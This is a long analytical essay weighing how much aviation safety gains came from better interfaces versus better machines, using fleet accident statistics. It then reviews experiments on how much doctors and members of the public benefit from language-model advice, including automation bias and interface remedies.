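Western Alaska has few roads, bad weather and many small airstrips without radar coverage. From 2000 the FAA's Capstone programme equipped commercial aircraft there with satellite navigation, a terrain map, and ADS-B, a link through which aircraft broadcast their positions. ADS-B In, the receiving side of the link, let pilots see nearby traffic and weather reports on a screen.

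The FAA usually reports that the accident rate of equipped aircraft in the region fell by 47% between 2000 and 2004. But the Capstone programme also brought weather stations, new instrument approaches, training, and ground stations that let controllers follow aircraft beyond the reach of radar. Smith and Mundra report in *Impact of ADS-B on Controller Workload* that the programme had equipped 208 aircraft by the end of 2004, and that these accounted for nearly all commuter and air-taxi flights by aeroplanes based in the region. This left hardly any similar local flights by unequipped aircraft for comparison.

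Howell and King, two analysts at the Regulus Group, later compared air taxis across Alaska with and without ADS-B In. The AEA Pilot's Guide reports that those with it had 55% fewer accidents, or roughly 90 avoided between 2005 and 2017, but no statistically significant reduction in fatal ones. AOPA describes a separate US-wide paper in which the same analysts found 53% fewer accidents and 89% fewer fatal ones. According to Aviation Safety, that paper counted only four types of accident that ADS-B In might plausibly affect.

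It is hard to see why the same equipment would prevent nearly nine in ten fatal accidents nationally and few or none in Alaska. The difference may come partly from the choice of accident types and partly from who buys the equipment. ADS-B In is optional, and owners who pay for it may also maintain their aircraft better and fly more carefully. Neither study was randomized. A halving of accidents is more than twice the 20% reduction the FAA had expected, so the displays could work unusually well, or some of the reduction could be due to more careful owners.

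One crash suggests that the package's audible traffic warning mattered. In May 2019 two sightseeing floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, killing six people. Both had ADS-B, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DHC-3 Otter and De Havilland DHC-2 Beaver*, and the weather was clear. Investigators found that neither aircraft's traffic display had given an alert. The FAA had replaced the original Capstone equipment in one aircraft with a newer unit that could show traffic but did not sound a warning.

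### Alerts, information and changes in use

The pilots at Ketchikan and the helicopter crew at Washington had a device that could show the other aircraft, but they had to be looking at it. TAWS and TCAS interrupt the crew and give one instruction, which matters when there are 30 seconds left. The pilot of a light aircraft with a moving map has to notice the high ground, realize that it is a threat and work out what to do. In the NTSB's study, collisions with terrain made up 16% of the glass group's accidents and 8% of the other group's, the only significant difference in accident type. Some of that difference is probably because the glass group flew more in cloud, but the map clearly did not protect these pilots from terrain as TAWS protected airline crews.

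An alert also gives pilots less reason to change how they fly than a glass cockpit does. Pilots are unlikely to plan a trip closer to a mountain because TAWS is on board, but a clear map and horizon can persuade a private pilot to set off in weather he would once have avoided. The manufacturers' association made this point in its response to the study, quoted in Aviation Safety, when it said that glass cockpits had themselves encouraged longer flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flying in cloud is four times as dangerous as flying in clear air, and that glass reduces this to twice as dangerous. If a pilot who used to spend 10% of the time in cloud now spends 40%, his average risk rises from 1.3 to 1.4 times that of clear air, even though each hour in cloud is safer.

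Another difference is that Potter and NBAA counted only the accidents that TAWS is designed to prevent, while the NTSB counted every accident in light aircraft, including burst tyres and bad landings. If 10% of light-aircraft accidents were CFIT, a perfect terrain warning would cut the total by 10%, and a study of 266 accidents would almost certainly not detect that reduction. This difference in what they counted explains part of the contrast between the success of TAWS and the null result for glass cockpits.

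Training also differed. Airlines drill their crews to pull up at once when TAWS sounds, and discipline or retrain those who don't. A private owner may have learned to use the cockpit screens from a manual and a computer program. The business pilots in NBAA's figures fall between these groups. They have professional training and much the same warning as the airlines, yet many hesitate when it sounds.

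## Accident statistics and the comparison of interfaces with machines

Terrain warnings made one kind of airline crash rare. The claim about interfaces is much broader because it concerns the total number of lives saved by better displays, controls and alerts, compared with the number saved by better engines, structures and systems. Testing it requires statistics on whole fleets over several decades.

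### How reliable engines became

Piston engines failed so often that airlines wanted at least four for a long flight over water. Between 1946 and 1952, piston airliners with two engines had engine-related accidents at 1.86 times the rate of those with four. Even with four engines, three Boeing 377 Stratocruisers had to land in the water because of engine and propeller problems, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Old Faithful*. A Boeing report, described in AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, found jet engines about ten times as reliable as the large piston engines of the 1950s.

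US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains how regulators relaxed this limit as engines improved. An aircraft type could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport only if it had no more than about 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. For 180 minutes, the maximum rate was 0.02, or one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. The FAA adds that shutdown rates had fallen to less than half those of the 1980s.

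A small improvement in each engine makes a large difference to a twin-engine aircraft. Let *λ* be the chance that an engine shuts down in any given hour, *T* the length of the flight and *t* the time needed to reach an airport, both in hours. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing one during the flight and the other before landing is about:

2*λT* × *λt* = 2*λ*²*Tt*

At the 0.02 standard, an eight-hour flight that stays within three hours of an airport has about one chance in 52 million of losing both engines. If the engines failed ten times as often, the chance would be 100 times higher, or about one in 520,000. Both engines can also fail from the same cause, for example if the fuel runs out or a mechanic makes the same mistake on both, so the FAA also set rules for fuel planning and for working on both engines at once.

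Airlines used part of this gain to save money. Extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, on routes that had once required three or four engines. An airline that switches from four engines to two saves on fuel and maintenance but has fewer engines to fall back on if one fails, so safety improved less than engine reliability did.

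Accident rates fell most steeply early on. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) reports that large US airlines had 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, and one or fewer after large jets arrived in the 1960s. The rate then hardly changed for three decades. GAO attributes the improvement partly to jets with "far more reliable engines" and to better instruments, navigation aids, warning equipment and radar coverage.

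Better engines must have contributed to the early fall, but the figures do not show how much. The 1959 rate covers only one year, and jets were not safe from the start. Airbus's jet-only statistics also show a peak in the accident rate in the 1960s. At least some of the fall therefore came after the switch to jets, as manufacturers and airlines learned to build and operate them.

Engine shutdown rates kept falling through much of the three decades in which the US fatal accident rate barely moved, which makes it harder to credit engines with the later gains. The most likely reason fatal accidents didn't fall too is that engine failures alone already caused too few fatal crashes for better engines to make much difference.

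### Rare failures and unprepared crews

The trade associations of American and European aerospace manufacturers studied accidents in which the crew mishandled an engine problem that should have been harmless. AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)* (1998) found that the rate of such accidents per departure had stayed about the same for many years, although engines had become much more reliable. There were about three a year in airline service worldwide and two more in training flights. They had become the largest group of engine-related accidents, accounting for 25% of the hull losses and fatal accidents over five years.

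The rate of these accidents is the rate of engine malfunctions multiplied by the chance that the crew responds wrongly. If malfunctions halve and the accident rate stays the same, the chance of a wrong response must have doubled. AIA/AECMA drew this conclusion and noted that many pilots had never experienced a real engine failure. Many simulators also lacked the noise and vibration of one. Another possible explanation is that engineers eliminated the simple faults first, leaving ones that are harder to recognize.

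The study began with a crash at Raleigh-Durham in December 1994, which killed 15 passengers and two crew. The pilot of a Jetstream 31, a small turboprop, apparently took a warning light to mean that an engine had failed, then lost control of the aircraft. The group found no clear evidence that the quality of engine displays affected how often crews responded wrongly, although this crash looks like an interface problem. It recommended better training and a review of the displays.

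Later evidence also indicates that human error remained a problem after engines became reliable. The ATSB called the rate of engine problems in jets "remarkably low" after reviewing more than 5.5 million flight hours from 2008 to 2012. According to the FAA's *CAAM lessons learned*, operational factors account for most of the engine-related risk that remains in established fleets. These factors include wrong responses to malfunctions, mishandling of engines that were working properly, and poor maintenance.

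### Four generations of jets

Airbus divides airliners into four generations by their cockpit and flight-control technology. For each generation it calculates an average rate over ten years:

| Generation | In service from | Main addition | Latest ten-year rate of fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
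| 3 | 1980 | Glass cockpit, FMS and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 |

The rates for generations 3 and 4 cover 2016–2025. The rates for generations 1 and 2 are older, because Airbus stops calculating a rate when a generation makes fewer than a million flights a year.

Airbus also compares particular kinds of accident, using averages over each generation's whole time in service. The rate of fatal CFIT accidents fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3. From generation 3 to generation 4, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents (LOC-I) fell by 91%, and runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, fell by 60%. Neither CFIT nor LOC-I accidents have killed anyone on a generation 4 aircraft in the last ten years.

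In the terms used here, the fall in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is mainly due to interfaces, though automation deserves part of the credit because the flight management system (FMS) also flies the route. The fall in loss-of-control accidents is due to automatic protection, if Airbus is right about the cause. For runway excursions, Airbus credits systems that manage the aircraft's energy, some of which warn the crew while others act automatically.

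Airbus puts accidents due mainly to a system failure in a separate category, so none of these comparisons measure what better engines or structures achieved. That category accounts for 5% of fatal accidents since 2005, compared with 32% for loss of control and 18% for CFIT. Airbus does not say how much larger that share was in the 1960s.

How much credit each generation deserves also depends on whether the improvement is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The fatal accident rate fell by 2.41 per million flights, from 2.45 to 0.04. The step from generation 1 to generation 2 accounts for 56% of this fall, the step to generation 3 for 40% and the step to generation 4 for only 4%. In proportion, however, the last step was larger than the first, with a fall of 71% compared with 55%. The 71% is the more relevant figure for an airline choosing between generations 3 and 4, but the last step's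 4% share of the total fall limits how much of the past improvement envelope protection can explain.

### Era, region and the publisher's interest

Each new generation also flew in a safer period, with better training, airports and air traffic control. Airbus's figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. Over the last 20 years the fatal CFIT rate for all jets fell by 94%, while the share of flights in aircraft with an FMS and TAWS rose from 68% to 99%.

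Suppose that older aircraft always had a CFIT rate of 1, in arbitrary units, and that equipped aircraft always had a rate 87% lower, or 0.13. The average for all flights would then be:

start: 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.13 ≈ 0.41

end: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.13 ≈ 0.14

That is a fall of 66%. For the fall to reach 94%, the rate among the equipped aircraft must also have dropped by about four-fifths. Part of the reason may be that the first ten-year average includes the late 1990s, when many aircraft with glass cockpits flew without TAWS. If so, glass cockpits account for less of the fall than Airbus's grouping implies, and terrain warnings account for more.

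The rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72% over the same 20 years. Even if generation 4 had grown from no flights to its present 59% of flights, a rate 91% lower on those flights would have reduced the average by only 54%. The retirement of generation 2, or improvements in aircraft without envelope protection, must explain the rest. Airbus's charts appear to show that loss of control had become much rarer before envelope protection. The last ten-year rate for generation 2 was 0.34 per million flights, and the present rate for generation 3 is 0.06, about 82% lower.

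Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes most of the effect of era. Generation 4 still has a much lower rate, at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights against 0.14. Without accidents that killed only people on the ground, the rates are 0.02 and 0.13. The difference in loss of control is unlikely to be due to chance. At generation 3's present rate of 0.06, 100 million flights would produce six fatal loss-of-control accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so they probably made more than 100 million over the ten years.

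The aircraft generations may still differ in who flies them and where. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, cite Arnold Barnett's estimates that a passenger's risk of death per flight between 2000 and 2007 was one in 14 million in the richest countries, one in 2 million in a middle group and one in 800,000 in the least developed. This 17-fold range is much wider than the three- to fourfold gap between generations 3 and 4.

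If older aircraft fly more often for airlines in poorer countries, some of the apparent benefit of envelope protection is due to better-funded airlines. This would explain the whole gap only if the two fleets flew in very different places. If the generation made no difference and flying were ten times as dangerous in some regions as in others, generation 3's accident rate would be three and a half times generation 4's if generation 3 made about 45% of its flights in the dangerous regions and generation 4 made only 5% there. Airbus does not break down its rates by region, but a difference that extreme seems unlikely.

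It is also hard to isolate the effect of terrain warnings on accident rates. Don Bateman, chief engineer at Honeywell, which makes terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS), told Flight International that the risk of controlled flight into terrain was one in 93 million flights for airlines in North America and western Europe and one in 16 million in much of the rest of the world. He said many airlines in Asia, South America and Africa had not added TAWS to their older aircraft. Some of the sixfold difference is probably due to the equipment, but airports and radar coverage also differ, and Honeywell had a commercial interest in the comparison.

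Airbus defines aircraft generations by technology rather than age. It puts the 737 MAX in generation 3 with the 737s of the 1980s because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls. This is consistent with Airbus's definitions, but it oddly means that the two crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function, are counted in the generation without envelope protection.

Moving the two MAX crashes from generation 3 to generation 4 would change the overall comparison only slightly. Generation 3 made 14.3 million flights in 2025. At about that number each year, its rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights means some 20 in ten years, and removing the two crashes would lower the rate to about 0.13. Adding them to generation 4 would raise its rate from 0.04 to perhaps 0.05 or 0.06, still less than half of generation 3's. The effect on the loss-of-control comparison could be larger, because generation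 3's rate of 0.06 per million means only about nine accidents, but investigators might class the MAX crashes as system failures instead.

Airbus also has an interest in the result. Its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, and it introduced envelope protection to airliners with the A320. It chose where to draw the lines between generations and which technology to credit for each. The accident counts come largely from official reports, so the difference between the generations is more trustworthy than the explanation for it. A better test would compare aircraft of similar size and age, with and without envelope protection, at the same airlines.

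### Pilot error in US airline mishaps

Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, instead examined 558 mishaps on US domestic airline flights from 1983 to 2002 to identify pilots' errors. An experienced commercial pilot read all the official reports and coded the errors and circumstances, so the coding was consistent over the 20 years. Mishaps were any events the NTSB counts as accidents, including those that seriously injured one person or badly damaged a parked aircraft.

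| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| With pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| Without pilot error | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Poor decisions by pilots | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| During take-off | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| While the aircraft was standing | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| While a vehicle pushed it back from the gate | 0 | 3.1 |

The total stayed flat because a rise in ground mishaps offset a fall in mishaps involving pilot error. The rates for standing aircraft and pushback rose by a combined 6.6, while the rate for mishaps involving pilot error fell by 5.7. In typical ground mishaps, a vehicle hit the aircraft or engine blast knocked over a ground worker. Baker and colleagues suggested that airports had become more crowded.

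A change of regulations may also have affected the total. In 1997 commuter flights with ten or more seats came under the same rules as the large airlines and so entered the data. In the decade before, scheduled commuter flights had 57 accidents per 10 million flights, compared with 35 for the airlines. Adding them should have raised the rate, so the improvement among the original airlines may have been larger than the table shows.

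The mishaps also became less severe, which the flat total does not show. The captain died in 11.8% of them in the first five years and 1.6% in the last five.

The pattern of errors gives some support to the idea that better information and teamwork contributed to the decline. Poor decisions about weather became 76% less common, although the share of mishaps involving weather fell by only 17%. Baker and colleagues credit cockpit displays that help pilots avoid bad weather and find their position, and think that CRM training probably improved crew interaction. The rates of mishaps due to carelessness and poor aircraft handling showed no trend. In one careless error, a DC-9 landed with its wheels up because the captain had left out the hydraulics check when reading the checklist.

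Baker and colleagues did not record which aircraft had the new displays or which crews had the training, so they could not test either explanation. Better forecasts and simulators could also have improved decisions. The crew interaction rates are based on few cases. The rate fell from 2.8 to 0.9 mishaps per 10 million flights, which corresponds to roughly nine mishaps in the first five years and five in the last five, when there were many more flights.

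Mechanical failure played a part in 117 of the mishaps, and its rate showed no significant trend. A halving of the rate would probably have been visible in data of this size, but a fall of a quarter could easily have been missed. So the improvement in US airline safety in these years seems to have come mainly from fewer pilot errors. The data do not cover the 1950s and 1960s, when machines probably improved most.

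### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The best-known claim about recent US safety gains is that fatality risk in commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". That phrase covers three of the four kinds of change discussed here, and crew training was a large part of the team's work.

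Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, explained in AeroSafety World (2007) how the team assigned credit. The team listed past US accidents and scored each for severity. It then estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each accident. As airlines and regulators carried out the projects, the team added up the expected reductions, which totaled 73% by 2007.

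The 73% is therefore an estimate of what the projects should have achieved, made by people who were responsible for them. The 73% and the 83% do not confirm each other, although they are close. Luck may also have played a part, because an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything. The US had 13 major fatal airline accidents, with 841 deaths, in the 30 months before the team began work.

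The projects combined several kinds of change. To reduce loss-of-control accidents, for example, the team recommended better displays and alerts, envelope protection, standard procedures and extra training. When several remedies address the same accident, there is no single right way to divide the credit among them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a display prevents 60% of a certain kind of accident, that a training course prevents 50%, and that a new procedure also prevents 50%. If they work independently, the share of accidents left is:

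(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10

Together the remedies prevent 90% of the accidents. If the display came first, it appears to have prevented 60 accidents in every 100. If it came last, only 25 accidents remained, and it prevented 15 of them. Averaging over every order credits the display with 35 of the 90. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it requires knowing how well each remedy works, and nobody had measured that.

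GAO had foreseen the difficulty in 2000, when it reviewed the FAA initiative that included the team. It recommended measuring the events that usually come before fatal accidents.

Pilots' voluntary reports, for example, showed that false warnings from terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) were making crews take the alerts less seriously. According to the FAA, analysts identified what triggered the false warnings, the safety team adopted two remedies, and pilots then reported fewer false warnings.

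### What the human-error share leaves out

The large share of accidents blamed on human error describes the accidents that remain, not the ones that no longer happen. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Accidents per million flights (illustrative) | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by machines | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Caused by people | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Total | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
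| Human share | 40% | 80% | |

The human share of accidents doubles to 80%, but improvements in machines account for 5.8 of the 9.0 accidents prevented per million flights, or 64% of the gain. Someone who looked only at the final 80% would wrongly conclude that most of the gain came from reducing human error. The 80% is still useful for deciding what to do next, because perfect machines would prevent only another 0.2 accidents per million flights.

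More generally, let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the total accident rates before and after, and let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the human shares. The human share of the gain is:

(*h*₀*T*₀ − *h*₁*T*₁) / (*T*₀ − *T*₁)

When the total has fallen by 90%, as in the table, today's human share has little effect on how much of the gain comes from fewer human-caused accidents. If the human share started at 40%, that portion is between 33% and 44%, whatever the final share is. It depends much more on the starting mix of causes, where the evidence, on early jets and piston airliners, is weakest.

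The actual shares have not clearly followed the pattern in the table. The mix of causes that Arbuckle and colleagues reported stayed roughly steady, and in the data Baker and colleagues analysed, the share of mishaps involving pilot error fell from 42% to 25%.

The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how analysts choose a cause. Suppose an engine fails during take-off and the crew then mishandles the failure. Oster and colleagues explain that an analyst who looks for the last chance to prevent the accident will blame the pilots, while one who looks for the event that started it will blame the engine. They prefer the second rule for comparing large numbers of accidents, partly because the first implies that pilots should be infallible in an emergency.

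They applied the second rule to 26 US airline accidents and attacks that killed passengers between 1990 and 2011. Equipment failure started 31% of them and accounted for 49% of the deaths, compared with 27% and 20% for pilot error. With so few cases, two or three large crashes could change these percentages considerably, but at least for large US airlines, they are hard to reconcile with Graeber and Mumaw's forecast that more reliable equipment would contribute almost nothing.

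By the same rule, pilot error started 70% of the fatal accidents among US commuter and charter flights in smaller aircraft, and 83% of those in Alaska. A figure of about 70% can therefore be correct for one part of aviation and far too high for another.

These shares allow a rough test of the claim about interfaces. In the illustration, interfaces could not have prevented more accidents than machines did, even if they accounted for the entire fall in human-caused accidents. Now suppose that the human share was 70% throughout, in line with that steady mix, and that the total again fell from 10 to 1. Human-caused accidents would have fallen by 6.3 and machine-caused ones by 2.7. If interfaces did nothing about machine failures, they would need to account for more than about 43% of the fall in human-caused accidents to have prevented more accidents than machines did. Training, procedures, simulators,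 air traffic control and envelope protection could also explain part of that fall, and no fleet statistics separate their effects from those of interfaces.

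## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

Researchers who study AI advice have an easier job than those who rely on fleet statistics. They can give two groups the same model through different interfaces, or different models through the same interface, and compare how many answers each group gets right. Most of the recent experiments use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and leave the final decision to a person.

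### How much of a model's advantage reaches its user

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could consult GPT-4, and the others had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

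The physicians therefore gained about an eighth of the model's advantage. If *H* is the person's score alone, *A* the AI system's score alone and *T* the person's score with the AI system's help, the share that reaches the user is:

*k* = (*T* − *H*) / (*A* − *H*)

If *k* stays at 1/8, a model that scores 10 points higher raises the user's score by only 1.25 points. An interface that raised *k* to 1/2 would add 6 points without any change to the model. A given rise in *k* adds more points when the model is further ahead of its user, so better models could make the interface more important. But *k* may change with the model, because a better model might give clearer explanations or people might trust it more.

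### Three models and 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the effect of changing only the model, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave British adults written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, with the second answer given on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

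| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Names one in conversation with a user | Chooses the best action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the best action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. GPT-4o alone chose the best action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 alone, but neither model's users did detectably better than the control group. With 600 answers per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points but was very unlikely to miss one of 16.

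Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages left out something the model needed. In seven of those conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

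Users then did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

Overall, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and at most about half of those led to a correct final answer. If a better model always mentioned a relevant condition and users still kept only half, they would be right about 50% of the time. If users kept every relevant condition that the existing models mentioned, they would be right about 69% of the time. A chatbot that asked for missing symptoms could help relevant conditions come up more often, but it is as hard to classify as envelope protection because it could count as a better model or a better interface.

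Testing the models without people did not reveal the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real people's results.

The user's knowledge probably matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students may know better than the public which details of a case to enter and which suggestions to take seriously.

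### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. (Effect sizes here are in standard deviations, as in the studies of crew training.) But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and this result depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

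| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

One of the experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI system, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, which was better than the people or the system did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

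In the experiments where the AI system alone outperformed the person alone, people with its help beat people without it by an effect size of 0.74 and fell short of the AI system by 0.54. They therefore gained roughly 58% of its advantage, although effect sizes like these don't add up exactly. Where the person alone did better, AI help improved their performance by about 0.46. Stronger AI systems therefore seem to help their users more.

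*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only studies from 2022–23. The latest evidence gives little support to one possible explanation, that newer AI combines better with people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI had a gain of 0.53 over people alone. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

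The gain over people alone has not grown since the first meta-analysis, as it should have if better models were enough. But the tasks and participants also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better models. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The standard in both meta-analyses is also slightly too strict, because which of two measured scores is higher depends partly on luck.

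The update found larger gains in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. This resembles Fitts's idea of giving people and machines the tasks each does better, though these experiments may also differ from the others in other ways. The earlier meta-analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether their gains were larger.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

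Safety depends a great deal on what people do when the advice is wrong, but average scores combine those cases with cases where the advice is right. In several trials, researchers have therefore deliberately included wrong advice, much as in the early experiments on automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious, deliberately inserted errors. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group that received faulty suggestions scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully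 protect the physicians from the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

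Pathologists resisted wrong advice much better in a trial that the developers of an AI system for lung tissue reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The system gave a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

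The overall effect of wrong advice depends on how often it occurs. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was about 60 points lower when the suggestion was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, this lowers their overall accuracy by 18 points, but if 2.3% are wrong, it lowers it by 1.4 points. This assumes they would react the same way to rare errors, which they might be less prepared for.

Other groups rely on AI advice to different degrees. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted those less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. A warning against trusting AI too much might improve the nurses' decisions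 but worsen the dermatologists'.

### Comparing changes to the interface

Appropriate reliance means following a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A remedy that makes people more suspicious may lead them to reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, so their overall score matters more than the number of errors they catch.

#### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The bare diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. The diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning improved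 accuracy by 12.2 points, 7.2 more than the bare diagnosis.

The interface may not account for all 7.2 points, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and one extra correct diagnosis in 20 could add as much as 5 points. The explanations also averaged 189 words instead of 63, which takes about half a minute longer to read at normal speed. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage over a bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points.

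Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not stop biased advice from making clinicians less accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations on average, while the 2026 update found larger gains where the AI system provided explanations. Step-by-step reasoning may have worked better than other kinds of explanation because a radiologist can check it against the image.

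#### Displayed confidence

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing the AI system's confidence either. A more elaborate display did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its answers. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each answer. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

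The physicians got a second opinion as well as a new interface, because the ratings came from three other language models. This is a bit like adding a second angle-of-attack sensor and an alert when the two disagree. The physicians also had unusually many errors to catch. If the whole benefit came from the three wrong answers, the display raised the score on each by about 15 points. At an error rate of 2.3%, the same effect would raise the overall score by only about a third of a point, and a few false red lights could cancel that gain.

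#### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to form their own view before seeing the AI system's should make their errors more independent of its errors. There is little direct evidence that this improves decisions. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received the AI system's opinion either before or after forming their own. Doctors in both groups diagnosed better than those using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI system did not clearly outperform the system alone.

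Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. In one, on investment, one tool recommended funds to buy, and another asked participants to describe their own plan and then commented on it. With the second tool, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades. The second tool also took more effort to use, and people who had settled on a plan found it hard to use suggestions that did not fit it. Participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred, partly because the recommendations gave them more new ideas.

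#### Prompts to check

A warning is easy to display. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested messages on 175 students who classified fictitious tissue samples. Some were told that the AI system was 20% wrong, others that it was 80% correct, and the rest were told neither. The study concludes that warning people about errors reduces how far they adopt the AI system's bias. The two messages give the same error rate, so a designer who chooses between them is partly choosing how suspicious users will be.

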